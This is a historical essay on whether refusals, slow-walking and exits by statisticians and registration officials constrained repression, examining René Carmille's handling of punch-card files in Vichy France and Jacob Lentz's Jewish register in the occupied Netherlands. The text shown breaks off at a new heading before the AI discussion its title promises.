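# Have refusals by technical staff ever held back repression? The historical record, and what changes if AI does the work

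## Why rulers need technical staff, and how to tell whether a refusal mattered

Governments need technical staff (statisticians, engineers, programmers and machine operators) to build and run systems that register, watch or sort large numbers of people. Many of these systems serve ordinary administration, such as taxes or pensions. Others serve repression, which means a state's use of identification, surveillance, detention or violence to control or persecute people. A system built for administration can later be used for repression. Since the 1940s, some technical staff whose employers wanted them to work on repressive systems, or on systems that critics call repressive, have refused, stalled, resigned or passed on what they knew, while others did the work. It is harder to establish whether the refusers' actions held anything back, as admirers often claim, than to judge whether they behaved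 well.

### Power as dependence on others

An old argument about political power gives a reason to expect refusals to have some effect. In *Servitude volontaire*, an essay he wrote around 1550 while still a student, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a single tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he argued, so he needs some of his subjects to spy on and beat the rest. La Boétie concluded that people could bring a tyrant down without attacking him if they stopped serving him.

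Four centuries later the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, distinguished power from violence, which most writers had treated as the same thing. She defined power as people's ability to act together, which always requires many people, whereas violence relies on implements and can, up to a point, be carried out by a few. Governments nearly always have far better weapons than their opponents, but this advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police carry out orders. In the Hungarian revolution the weapons changed hands within hours. Arendt argued that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers, and that only "robot soldiers" could remove this need for people.

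The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, developed the idea into a theory that people planning resistance could use. He listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions (punishments). All six depend on cooperation, which people can withdraw. Sharp listed skills and knowledge separately from the number of helpers, so a small group could matter if it has a skill the ruler cannot do without. He also observed that the more extensive and detailed a ruler's control is, the more help it takes. Collecting a lump sum from each village takes only a few collectors, while recording every resident's address, religion and employer takes forms, machines, and people who can enter the data from the forms into the machines.

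### The objection that a few helpers are enough

La Boétie saw the difficulty himself, and later in the same essay, known in English as *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, he dropped the picture of one man facing a nation. Four or five people keep the tyrant in place, he wrote, and half a dozen have his ear. Six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand more hold offices under the six hundred, until a chain of favours ties in millions. Almost as many people then gain from tyranny as would prefer liberty. A ruler in this position can do without general consent if he has the support of enough of the right people, and he can pay them for it.

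The later writers conceded much of this. Arendt allowed that the number of a tyrant's helpers "may be rather restricted", and she thought Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre if used against Stalin or Hitler. Sharp accepted that loyal police can punish everyone else, and that rulers can deal with unorganised subjects "one by one". In his account, whether disobedience frustrates a ruler depends on how many people disobey, how extensive the institutions that join them are, and how much the ruler relies on both.

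In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), a sympathetic critique, Brian Martin argued that dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out most of what keeps workers at their posts. Differences of status, pay, skill, gender and ethnicity divide them. Some owe the regime favours, and others are compromised by having already taken part in repression. In a bureaucracy nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates, so it is hard to say who the ruler is. When workers walk out, a company can usually replace them easily. Martin added that the theory works best where there is an obvious oppressor. This limits how well it applies to programmers in a democracy, who may object to a contract that their colleagues regard as lawful policing or national defence.

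Much of this disagreement depends on replaceability, meaning how easily someone else can do a refuser's work. If willing substitutes are plentiful, La Boétie's chain of favours holds and the ruler can quickly replace anyone who refuses. Sharp's theory partly applies when substitutes are scarce, even if only a few people refuse.

### How technical staff differ from soldiers and officials

Sharp's examples of people who might withhold their help are mostly workers, officials, soldiers and police. Technical staff differ from these groups in some ways that make their refusals more effective and in others that make them less effective.

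Rulers often depend on only a few technical staff, so a single refusal can be more disruptive than it would be among soldiers. An army can lose a hundred conscripts and carry on, while a registry office may have only three people who understand its sorting machines. But such a small group is also easy to watch, promote or arrest. Their skills take years to learn, which makes them hard to replace, at least for a time. Designing a register may require a rare mathematician, but clerks with a manual may be able to run it. A specialist therefore has more leverage by refusing before the design exists than after handing it over.

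Technical staff also work far from the people their work harms. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see it, while a programmer sees a table of names and may not know what the next office will do with it. Arendt wrote that weapons become more inhumane as the distance between opponents grows, and she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because it leaves no one to answer for what it does. This distance probably makes technical staff less likely to refuse than they would be if they had to watch an arrest.

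The main advantage technical staff have is that other people can seldom check their work. An officer can see whether a soldier fired, but he usually cannot tell whether a matching program needs two months or four, or whether one wrong match in ten is the best the data allow. To find out, he needs a second specialist, and he is already short of specialists. La Boétie observed that a ploughman has done his duty once he does what he is told, while a tyrant's close servants must guess his wishes and do more than he asks. Difficult technical work needs some of the same willingness, and a frightened or resentful engineer can withhold it without disobeying any order.

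### Four forms of non-cooperation

Non-cooperation means withholding work or help that a project needs, openly or secretly. Among technical staff, it takes four main forms. Suppose an interior ministry orders a program that matches a banned union's membership list against the national address file.

Open refusal means declining a task, or protesting against it, under one's own name, as when an engineer writes to the minister that she will not build a system. Slow-walking means appearing to comply while delaying the work or doing it badly. An engineer might spend five months cleaning data that were already clean, then set the matching rules so strictly that any misspelt surname drops out. Exit means leaving the job, for example by taking a post abroad, and it can remove the only working knowledge of an address file. A leak passes inside information to people who can act on it, as when an engineer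 copies the finished list and gets it to the union two days before the arrests.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) provides terms for telling these apart. People who are unhappy with an organisation or a country can leave, which he called exit, or speak up to try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty can persuade them to stay and use voice. The engineer who moves abroad chooses exit. The one who writes to the minister uses voice, and backs it by withholding her labour. The leaker also uses voice, but speaks to outsiders instead of her superiors, probably anonymously. Slow-walking is neither exit nor voice, because the engineer keeps his post and says nothing while withholding effort.

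Hirschman argued that exit badly weakens voice when the people who leave are an organisation's most valuable members. An office whose most principled programmer resigns loses her skill and the person most likely to object, stall or warn someone the next time. But leaving weakens resistance only where staying would have allowed some. Heins (2020), in *Can the Refugee Speak?*, quotes Hirschman on the young Jews who, like himself, emigrated after Hitler took power and left a severely weakened community behind. Hirschman added that effective voice was by then impossible whether one stayed or went, and that his sense of guilt might be "intellectually absurd".

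Exit and voice can also reinforce each other. Hirschman's later essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) attributes the fall of the East German regime in 1989 to mass flight to the West combined with growing demonstrations at home. A specialist who resigns and publishes her reasons attempts the same combination on a much smaller scale.

### A test for whether a refusal mattered

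A refusal counts as a constraint if it stopped the project, or made it later, narrower or more expensive than it would otherwise have been. Four questions help to establish whether it did.

1. What did the technical staff withhold?
2. Did the project stop, slow down, shrink or cost more?
3. Was there a substitute route, meaning another system, supplier or method that reached the same end without the refusers?
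4. What else could explain the outcome?

The first question separates non-cooperation from complaint. Sharp made the same distinction between protest, which is mainly symbolic, and non-cooperation, which withholds something. If a thousand programmers sign a petition but all keep working the next morning, they haven't withheld anything yet. The petition may still work by embarrassing the employer or making a walkout believable, but then we would need to examine the embarrassment or the threat.

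Delay is the hardest effect to evaluate. A three-week delay may save lives if people use the time to hide, but it may make no difference if the police are in no hurry. The third question matters because repression can continue after the project meant to serve it has stopped. For example, a ministry may abandon its matching program and arrest people from a paper list instead. The refusal then protected people only if the paper list was slower to use or missed people whom the program would have caught.

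Many good stories fail the fourth question because something else explains most or all of the delay. Suppose a register was due in January but was not ready until July, and its staff later said they had deliberately worked slowly for those six months. If the sorting machines arrived only in June, nobody could have finished before then, so the staff caused at most one month of the delay. Budget cuts, lawsuits, a lost war or a quarrel between two departments can also explain a delay. Sometimes the records do not show what caused it, and the effect of the staff's actions is then unknown, which is different from finding that they had no effect.

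None of the four questions is about courage. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), Arendt argued that the few who refused to take part in public life under the Nazis did so "not because the world would then be changed for the better" but because they could not otherwise have lived with themselves. She also thought refusal would be an effective weapon if enough people joined in. A person who refuses alone can be entirely right as a matter of conscience and still change nothing, because her manager may give the task to someone else, she may already have handed over the part that mattered, or the project may never have needed her part. A departure can also have an effect without being a matter of conscience, since an engineer who emigrates for a better salary takes away as much skill as one who leaves in disgust.

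### What survives in the records

Research on peasants shows most clearly why slow-walking leaves less evidence than other forms of refusal. In *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989), the political scientist James C. Scott described how Malaysian rice farmers evaded an official Islamic tithe of one tenth of the harvest. Some never registered their land. Others understated their crop, delivered less than they had declared, or handed over damp rice mixed with straw and stones. In Scott's local sample, less than a fifth of the required grain reached the state. Nobody rioted or petitioned, and only someone who compared the harvests with the tithe received could have detected the evasion.

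Quiet resisters are safe only as long as they stay out of the files, while open movements produce manifestos, membership lists, police reports and newspaper stories. Officials also have a reason to keep quiet about evasion, because publicising it would mean admitting that a policy is unpopular and their authority weak. Often they do not know about it. *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, an assessment of Scott's work, lists dominant classes' ignorance of what happens beneath them as one of the three main points in his analysis.

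The comparison with technical staff is limited. Thousands of farmers can spread a risk that three programmers cannot. The Malaysian government also held back from prosecutions because it needed Muslim votes. When Soviet peasants hid and destroyed their produce in 1929 and 1930, Stalin responded with full collectivisation, which Scott conservatively estimates killed ten million people.

Open refusals leave records such as letters and dismissals, sometimes trials, and later biographies. An engineer who ruins a register by working slowly leaves only a late register, which looks much like one delayed by bad machines or poor management. If he was good at it, his superiors never suspected him. Histories therefore probably overrepresent open refusal relative to deliberate delay. They can also err in the other direction, because after a regime falls, people who worked for it have good reason to remember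 ordinary delays as sabotage, and their old colleagues have little reason to contradict them.

Scott advised historians to look for indirect traces, such as missed quotas, shrinking deliveries and complaints from the authorities about shirking. For a technical system, the equivalents would be an office that fell behind schedule while a similar one did not, errors with no technical cause, or a superior's memo complaining about the delay at the time. A claim of sabotage supported by such records from the time is more credible than one that first appears in a memoir.

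## France, 1940 to 1944: René Carmille and the punch-card files

The best-known case of deliberate delay by technical staff comes from France under German occupation. René Carmille, who ran the national statistics service and its punch-card machines, delayed a file on Jews. He died in Dachau in January 1945. There is almost no evidence that he reprogrammed the machines. According to a popular story, he did so to stop them from ever recording who was Jewish, and this saved tens of thousands of people from deportation, but the police in Paris did not need his machines to find the people they arrested.

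### How the machines sorted people

The cards Carmille used had eighty columns, a format he had brought back from a visit to Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary. Clerks used a code book to turn each answer on a paper form into a number, then punched a hole at that number's position in the column reserved for the answer. In the machine, a hole closed an electrical circuit and the machine counted the pulse, as heise online's *Numbers, please! The punch card* explains. A sorter read one column at a time and dropped each card into a pocket according to the hole's position. To find tank mechanics living in Lyon, an operator sorted the cards by the columns for place, took out the Lyon cards, and sorted those by the columns for trade. Even with the first American machines of around 1890, one operator could sort 7,000 cards a day, according to Timandra Harkness's *Technology is Not the Problem* (2025).

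The machines could sort cards only by the information clerks had punched into them. But a file made to find mechanics could later be used to find members of a religion if somebody added a column for it. An identity number let clerks match a person's cards from different sources even when the name was misspelt or the address had changed.

### A civilian register that hid an army

Carmille had worked in army intelligence before he became an army comptroller in 1924. He wanted to use punch cards for mobilisation, and in December 1934 he proposed giving every boy a twelve-digit number at birth so that the army could call up each age group quickly. After the defeat of June 1940, Germany occupied the north of France and left the south to Marshal Pétain's government at Vichy, which collaborated with the occupiers. The armistice cut the French army to 100,000 men and closed its local recruitment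 offices. Several generals wanted to be able to raise a larger army later. In August 1940 Carmille proposed making the recruitment staff civilians who would keep a population register.

Vichy set up the Demography Service that November, with headquarters in Lyon and about twenty regional branches. *Les archives de la statistique des ministères économiques et financiers* (d'Angio-Barros, 2015) records that it grew out of the old recruitment offices. Its clerks began punching cards for 2.5 million demobilised soldiers, with details including their military skills. The service's military purpose was poorly disguised, and on 25 December 1940 the collaborationist politician Marcel Déat published a newspaper article describing it as a camouflaged recruitment file.

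Because the register was officially civilian, it had to include women, so Carmille added a digit for sex, bringing the number to thirteen digits. A Frenchman born in Mâcon in May 1885, and entered eighth in that month's register, was given the number 1-85-05-72070-008. The 1 stood for a male citizen, the next four digits for the year and month of birth, the next five for the place, and the last three for his position in the register. Between March and August 1941, court clerks copied out the births of the previous sixty years to supply the data. France still uses the number for social security.

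Lévy (2020), a former editor of several French statistical journals, writes in *Justice pour René Carmille* that the service had prepared the secret call-up of 250,000 men by the summer of 1942. The army never used the mobilisation files in mainland France. Carmille had them destroyed after German troops occupied the south in November 1942, following the Allied landings in North Africa. In Algiers, French forces took over his regional office that December and used its cards to raise an army quickly. They put Algerian Jews into separate pioneer units with harsh discipline. In Algeria, unlike in mainland France, Carmille's service had marked Jews with a first digit of 5 or 6.

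### Two censuses that people often confuse

In July 1941 Carmille's service held a census of occupations in the southern zone, covering people aged roughly 14 to 65. It gave him current addresses and trades for the mobilisation list. Question 11 asked whether the person was "of Jewish race" and, if so, whether they qualified for an exemption from the law that barred Jews from most public posts. The form's definition was circular because it counted anyone with three grandparents "of Jewish race" as Jewish, and each grandparent's race depended on the race of their own grandparents.

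Accounts differ on whether Carmille tried and failed to keep the question off the form or accepted it as a ruse. Lévy thinks Carmille accepted it as a decoy, to keep the justice ministry cooperative while its clerks copied the birth registers. Nobody has found a tabulation of the answers. The one use Lévy mentions was to excuse from Vichy's compulsory youth camps a few young men who had declared themselves Jewish. If Lévy is right, nobody counted the answers, but staff could still look up an individual's answer.

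The census of Jews was a separate operation. A law published on 14 June 1941 gave Jews in both zones one month to file a declaration with their prefect (the state's chief official in each département) listing their family, occupation and property. Four days later Carmille wrote to Xavier Vallat, Vichy's commissioner for Jewish questions. He asked for the results and offered to help design the form, so that the two services could identify Jews who had not declared themselves. Vallat turned him down because he thought punching the data would take too long and preferred the handwritten card files the Paris police already used.

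By December Vallat had changed his mind. The police section that was supposed to process the declarations had neither the staff nor the equipment, so he sent the declarations to Carmille's workshops in Limoges and Clermont-Ferrand and asked the interior ministry for 400,000 francs to pay for the work. He expected Carmille's staff to create a file and update it daily.

Carmille was in no position to refuse the request, but he insisted on full control of the work, arguing that it raised serious technical problems. He then told his staff by word of mouth to go slowly, and his service never delivered what had been requested. When German police arrested him in February 1944, it had produced only part of a statistical table, in a single copy. The table gave the number of Jews by sex, département, nationality and occupation, and contained no names. Most of its cells held a zero or a one. The demographer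 Marcel Croze found it in 1946 at INSEE, the national statistics institute that succeeded Carmille's service.

### Where the story of column 11 comes from

The American journalist Edwin Black brought the story to a wide public in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001). Black wrote that in column 11, which was for Jewish identity, "the holes were never punched", and that Carmille kept more than 100,000 cards on Jews from the Germans. His notes cite only one source for both statements, a paper by Carmille's son Robert. Robert was replying to a government commission, whose report was published as *Le "Fichier juif"* (Rémond 1996) after the discovery in 1991 of a wartime file on Jews had set off a public controversy. Black relies on that report for many of the letters and figures in his chapter, but not for the claim about the unpunched holes.

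In Black's version, the clerks did not punch column 11. The reprogramming appears in a 2015 article for the engineers' association IEEE, in which Amanda Davis wrote that Carmille "hacked his own machines" so that they would never punch that column. *The First Hacker* (shkspr.mobi, 2021), a blog post, quotes her with approval and presents Carmille as a model of the ethical hacker. Harkness is more careful and introduces the sabotage of the machines with "some say". None of them cites a wartime document for the sabotage.

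The detail is also technically odd. Question 11 was a line on a paper form, while column 11 is a position on a card, and the two numbers need not correspond. Nobody would have needed to alter a machine to leave the answer out, because clerks worked from the forms and would have skipped question 11 if their instructions gave it no column. The absence of any tabulation is consistent with deliberate obstruction, but equally consistent with an office that wanted addresses and trades for its secret army and never planned to process the question.

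A second official inquiry looked at the statistical service itself. Jean-Pierre Azéma, Raymond Lévy-Bruhl and Béatrice Touchelay delivered *Mission d'analyse historique sur le système statistique français de 1940 à 1945* to the head of INSEE in 1998. They cited Carmille's statement that the service's purpose excluded "any police role". They also concluded that a law on changes of address, which his service had helped draft, became one of the regime's most efficient means of repression. Carmille's defenders, starting with his son, say that both inquiries mixed up the various files.

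### How much of the delay was deliberate

The evidence that Carmille slowed the census of Jews is better than the evidence for the reprogramming, because the unfinished table survives. But the spoken orders left no written record, and what is known of them comes from people sympathetic to him. The delay also had several causes unrelated to resistance.

The forms came late. Vallat had announced about 140,000 declarations, but by 3 June 1942 Carmille's offices had received only 109,066, including 17,980 that arrived on or after 4 May. The service could therefore have caused about two years of delay at most, not the three that admirers often claim. Many declarations lacked the person's sex, occupation or nationality. Many of the people declared came from abroad or from Alsace, which Germany had annexed, and so had no identity number. Machines and cards were also scarce. Germany had removed hundreds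 of punch-card machines from France in 1940. IBM's French subsidiary fell so far behind on its deliveries to Carmille that it asked for an extra year, and in some months it received 15 tons of card paper when its customers needed 50.

The service was also slow at work that Carmille wanted done. In 1943 it had to check applications for a new national identity card and give each applicant a number, which helped build his own register. The interior ministry expected this step to take less than twenty days, but it took months. The Clermont-Ferrand office, one of the two that held the declarations of Jews, issued two different numbers to Marshal Pétain's wife. Some of the staff were in the resistance and may have held up the identity cards on purpose, but much of the trouble came from badly completed forms and a shortage of stamping machines.

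Ordinary inefficiency probably does not explain the whole delay. Carmille's office could prepare a call-up of 250,000 men by the summer of 1942, so it should have been able to punch 110,000 forms by early 1944 if he had pressed for it. He at least gave the work a very low priority and very likely obstructed it, but the records are not enough to establish how many months he added.

The Germans suspected Carmille's Lyon office of being a secret mobilisation bureau, according to a statement by Walter Wilde, a German counter-intelligence agent, that Black reproduces. The statement does not mention a missing list of Jews. Carmille was arrested after the Gestapo had traced members of Marco Polo, a resistance network to which he belonged. Klaus Barbie, the Gestapo chief in Lyon, tortured him for two days before the Germans deported him.

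### The case against Carmille, and Henri Bunle's offers

Seltzer and Anderson (2001) judge Carmille much more harshly in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, a review of cases in which governments used population data to deport, intern or kill people. They count him among the heads of statistical offices who exploited the political climate of the occupation to propose large new data collections, and they think these proposals put vulnerable people at further risk.

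This judgement concerns what Carmille built, while Lévy's praise mostly concerns what he did with it afterwards, so both can be partly right. A law of May 1941, for example, obliged everyone who moved house to report their new address. Carmille needed the reports to keep track of his reservists, and the police wanted them to watch people's movements. In 1942 alone officials recorded 4.4 million moves, equivalent to about 11 per cent of the population. The identity number designed by Carmille's service also made the new identity card harder to forge, and from August 1943 Jews in the Paris area were among the first to receive that card, stamped "Juif". Members of the service nevertheless smuggled a model of the card and a stamping machine to British intelligence, and used death notices to produce false papers for resisters and Jews.

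Carmille's letter to Vallat is the hardest document to interpret. Lévy regards its offers of help as bait from an experienced intelligence officer. But a man who sincerely wanted the data for his register would have written much the same letter. Even if the offers were bait, they put other people in danger, because their success depended on Carmille keeping control of the forms. If the Germans had arrested him in 1942, a more willing director might have taken over a file that Carmille had asked for.

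A more willing statistician, Henri Bunle, was already available. He headed the Statistique générale de la France, an older and poorer office whose staff resented Carmille's large new service. On 4 March 1941 Bunle offered the interior minister his office's help in centralising the information on Jews that the prefects were gathering. On 7 April he made the same offer to Vallat's commission, which was nine days old, and promised to keep the results strictly secret from everyone else. Vichy declined both offers. Bunle later explained that his punch-card equipment had no work because the usual population census of 1941 had not taken place, and he gave no ideological reason.

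If Carmille had openly refused, Vallat could have given the work to Bunle, who had the necessary machines and skills and had volunteered twice. By accepting the work, Carmille kept it away from Bunle, and in October 1941 his service absorbed Bunle's office. Bunle became acting director after Carmille's arrest in 1944, but the register of Jews still did not exist when the Allies liberated France later that year. Bunle may have had too little time to finish it, or the staff may have kept stalling.

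### The police already had a card file

On 16 and 17 July 1942, more than 7,000 French police and gendarmes arrested 13,152 Jews, most of them foreign or stateless, in Paris and its suburbs. Of those arrested, 4,115 were children. The police shut 8,160 people in a cycling stadium, the Vélodrome d'Hiver, for five days with no food and a single source of water. The police then moved them to transit camps, and the Germans deported them from there to Auschwitz. Fewer than a hundred of those arrested in the round-up survived.

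For this operation the police mainly used a card file of foreign Jews kept by André Tulard, a deputy director at the Paris police prefecture. The file went back to October 1940, when 149,734 people in Paris and the surrounding département registered at police stations under a German order covering Jews in the occupied zone. Tulard's staff filled in cards of different colours by hand or on typewriters. They apparently took nothing from the census of June 1941, so the declarations in Carmille's workshops had no part in the round-up. Tulard's file gave the police a substitute for those declarations, and it was in use before Carmille received any forms.

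The file was not very good. In May 1941 the police delivered 6,494 summonses, and at most 3,700 men turned up. That December the police planned to round up a thousand professionals, but the file yielded only 743 correct addresses. The police had other ways to reach the numbers they wanted. In August 1941 they sealed off part of Paris, blocked the metro exits and seized Jewish men in the street, arresting 4,078 over four days. In December they stopped foreign Jews at random until they had enough. Errors in the cards gave some people a chance to escape, but the police arrested others in their place.

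Black nevertheless treats the machines as a main reason why a much smaller share of Jews died in France than in the Netherlands, where a well-equipped registration office cooperated. Historians objected as soon as the book appeared. Friedländer (2001) argued in *Was IBM Good For the Jews?* that the SS and the French police had obtained the names and addresses of foreign Jews without the machines, whereas most French Jews escaped. If the lack of punch-card lists had been decisive, it should have protected the foreigners as well. David Cesarani, reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, called the comparison reductive because it left out differences in the type of occupation, the terrain and the timing of the deportations. He added that the machines only sped up the handling of data people had already collected.

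### What the delay could have prevented

The delay cannot have saved anyone from the round-ups of 1941, which took place before Carmille's workshops had the declarations. It probably also made little difference in Paris in July 1942, when the police had their own file and enough men to search thousands of homes.

It could have mattered more in the south, and for people who had moved. Black writes, again relying on the son's paper, that Carmille held the only copy of the central file. But local officials had other records, because Vallat had ordered prefects to set up card files on Tulard's model. These local files aged quickly. In December 1941 the prefect of Tarn, in the southern zone, complained that the June census results were already out of date because nobody was systematically recording changes of address. Carmille's service was the only office that could have solved this problem,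 because it held the declarations and also received the reports of people moving house. By matching the two, it could have given the police a national list of Jews with current addresses, including those who had fled from one département to another.

No such list existed when German troops entered the southern zone in November 1942 or at any later point in the occupation. People who had declared themselves in 1941 and then moved were therefore harder to find, although they still had to fear identity checks, informers and police searches. Nobody has established how many people escaped arrest for this reason. Even Black gives no number of lives saved, and the popular figure of tens of thousands appears to rest on the comparison with the Netherlands that Friedländer and Cesarani rejected.

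## The Netherlands, Norway and the United States: registration experts who helped, and a few who did not

In 1941 Jacob Lentz, the Dutch civil servant who headed the national inspectorate of population registers, produced a card index of nearly all the Jews in the Netherlands for the German occupiers, something Carmille's service never gave Vichy. About 27 per cent of the 140,000 people whom the Germans classed as Jews in the Netherlands survived the occupation, compared with 60 per cent in Belgium and 75 per cent in France. If registration caused this gap, a few experts in The Hague could have saved tens of thousands of lives by deliberately doing their work badly. Otherwise, the Dutch case is much weaker evidence for the power of technical staff.

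### Lentz's register and identity card

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the director of the Dutch national statistics bureau, reported rapid progress on a population registration system that would follow each resident "from cradle to grave". Seltzer and Anderson recount that he expected it to simplify town halls' work and help social research. Lentz succeeded him as head of population registration, so he already had a modern register when the Germans arrived.

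In October 1940 the occupiers ordered every Dutch person over the age of fourteen to carry an identity card, and Lentz designed it. According to DBNL's *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd*, he printed a background pattern in purple ink that became invisible under a quartz lamp. The printed text was so sensitive to acetone that a forger who used it would probably damage the card. The card also carried a photograph and a print of the right index finger. Experts in Germany thought it considerably better protected than the German card. Lentz could therefore have obeyed the order with a much weaker design without giving the Germans much reason to complain.

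The card could still be forged. Alice Cohn, a German Jewish graphic artist who worked for the Dutch resistance, filled in blank cards, exchanged photographs and altered details, and the National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* credits her with saving hundreds of people. But a forgery that passed inspection in the street could still be detected later, because Lentz's inspectorate kept a receipt for every card issued, with the holder's photograph and signature, and the police could compare a suspect's card with it.

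### The registration of 1941

In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the Netherlands for Hitler, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) puts the total at 160,820. The Germans classed 140,001 of them as Jews, usually because they had three or four Jewish grandparents. As far as historians know, hardly anyone refused to register. *Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017), a study of more than 77,000 Amsterdam Jews, suggests this was because most people's acquaintances already knew they were Jewish and municipal registers commonly recorded religion. People could also hardly have foreseen the deportations in early 1941.

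Officials were just as compliant. In the autumn of 1940 the German occupiers required public employees to sign a declaration that they were not Jewish. Fewer than ten of more than 200,000 refused, according to Wynia's Week's *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend*. Open protest began only when the Germans dismissed the Jewish officials.

In Amsterdam, residents collected their forms in February 1941 and had to return them by 7 April. Clerks compared each form with the population register, marked the person's card there with a "J" and attached a clip. Municipalities sent the forms to The Hague, where Lentz's staff used them to make two copies of a separate card index of Jews. One copy went to the German office that selected people for deportation. In a letter of 21 August 1941, Lentz himself chased municipalities that had not yet sent in their forms (Bulmash Family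 Holocaust Collection, *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities in Neth*).

But the index took too long for the German security police. The 80,000 registrations in Amsterdam delayed the whole project, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, a body through which the Germans controlled the Jewish population. The police therefore began ordering municipalities, province by province, to send their own lists of Jewish residents. Three provinces received this order as early as January 1941. In 1942, before the deportations began, the police demanded new lists.

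With these municipal lists, the police would still have had names and addresses from hundreds of town halls if Lentz had stalled on his index as Carmille did. Only refusals by a large number of mayors and clerks could have stopped them. Lentz's identity card would have been harder to replace, because its quality depended much more on his skill. He did eventually try to leave. EHRI's archive inventory *Stukken betreffende de afwijzing van de ontslagaanvrage van J.L. Lentz* lists a file from 1943 on the rejection of his request to resign. By then the card and the index both existed, so the Germans would have lost little if he had left.

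### Does registration explain the Dutch death toll?

The Dutch historian J. C. H. Blom thought registration mattered a great deal. In a 1987 comparison of western European countries, he stressed how thoroughly Dutch officials had carried out German measures. His main examples were the nearly complete population register and the identity cards.

Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes tested such explanations by comparing Dutch towns. They found wartime registration lists for 306 of the 496 municipalities that had Jewish residents, with 126,619 names. They then used a computer to look for each person in a memorial book of the dead, matching by date of birth and the first two letters of their names. They counted anyone without a match as a survivor, so misspellings slightly inflated the survival rate, to 29.6 per cent instead of about 27.1.

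The survival rate of Jews ranged from 20 per cent in the province of Drenthe to 56 per cent in Zeeland. Zeeland's figure is based on only 174 people, but the rate was also high in Utrecht province, at 51 per cent of 3,802. In the city of Groningen 23 per cent survived, compared with 52 per cent in Enschede. All these places had registered Jews in the same way, so registration cannot explain the differences between them. Among the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish residents, survival was lower where more of the local policemen were pro-German and higher where a larger share of the Jews had converted to Christianity. Croes thinks the converts' Christian friends and relatives helped other Jews as well.

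His data do not justify his conclusion that nearly complete registration cannot be the reason for the low Dutch survival rate. A system that was the same everywhere cannot explain why Drenthe lost a larger share of its Jews than Utrecht, but it could have raised the number of deaths in both. Testing this requires comparing the Netherlands with places that registered Jews differently or not at all.

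Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, made this comparison for 21 countries and regions that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. He found that registration by itself had no significant effect on the share of Jews killed. Twenty-one cases that differ in many other ways are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but some of his examples are hard to reconcile with a large one. Every Belgian municipality took part in registering Jews. Antwerp hired forty extra staff for the work and Brussels twenty, and officials passed changes of address to the German security police. In parts of eastern Europe, the Germans and their helpers registered fewer Jews but killed a larger share of the Jewish population.

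Belgium also provides some evidence that better registration led to more deaths. In Antwerp 65 per cent of the Jews died, compared with 37 per cent in Brussels. The historian Lieven Saerens attributes part of this difference to Antwerp's earlier registration of foreign Jews and its more careful records of who had collected a yellow star. Other historians add that the Antwerp police were more willing to help with the arrests.

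Tammes also describes what the Germans did when they had no lists of Jews. In Athens, the Italians destroyed their lists when they withdrew in 1943, and Rabbi Elia Barzilai and the leaders of the Jewish community refused to supply new ones. The German commander then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue, and the deportations from Athens followed in March 1944. In the part of France that Italy had occupied, SS men without lists seized men in the street and deported those who were circumcised.

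Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller examined how the occupiers carried out the arrests to find the causes of the gap. Their *La persécution des Juifs en Belgique et aux Pays-Bas* (1998) compared the Netherlands with Belgium because the two countries had similar populations and systems of government. They added France to the comparison in *General Introduction Part II*, written for the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI). The police figures below come from that text.

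| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Share who survived | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| German police in the country | 4,700 | 1,800 | 7,400 |
| Share of victims arrested by the regular local police | 24% | 17% | at least 61%, including deaths in French-run camps |

Griffioen and Zeller attribute about a third of the gap between the Netherlands and Belgium to the Dutch regular police, who arrested almost 19 per cent of all the Jews in the country. The Belgian police helped arrest 7 per cent. Timing also contributed to the gap, because violent public round-ups in the summer of 1942 drove Belgium's remaining Jews into hiding early, and organised networks to hide people formed there about eight months sooner than in the Netherlands. In France, the Vichy government suspended large-scale arrests that autumn after church leaders protested.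 Griffioen and Zeller do not include registration among the causes in their conclusions, although Tammes notes that their 2008 doctoral thesis treats it as an important factor.

Their account of the Dutch deportations suggests how an address list could matter when combined with other methods. The Germans granted temporary exemptions from deportation, which covered up to 46,000 people in December 1942, and then gradually withdrew them. Many people who trusted an exemption stayed at their registered addresses, where the police arrested them during the evening curfew. The list was of little use against people who had already gone into hiding.

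At least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands, by Croes's estimate, and the Germans and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium, where a similar number hid, they caught at most 8,240. Croes thinks the difference came from how hard the police and their allies searched. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis, who received a bounty for each Jew they found, caught about 8,370 people, some of them in hiding. Lentz's identity card probably made hiding more dangerous, because a person with a poor forgery risked arrest at every check. Croes's figures do not show how many people the police caught this way.

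As further evidence that registration mattered, Seltzer and Anderson cited the lower death rate of Jewish refugees in the Netherlands compared with Dutch Jews. They thought the best explanation was that refugees had avoided registering. But in Croes and Tammes's data, where everyone was on a registration list, German Jews in Amsterdam still survived more often than Dutch Jews. Something else must have protected them, perhaps the exemptions that German Jews on the Jewish Council could obtain for one another.

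Registration very likely made the arrests in the Netherlands easier, and it may have raised the number of deaths. But it cannot explain most of the gap in survival rates with Belgium, where officials also registered Jews carefully. So even if Lentz had been much less helpful, the Dutch survival rate would probably not have come close to the Belgian one.

### The attacks on the files in Amsterdam and The Hague

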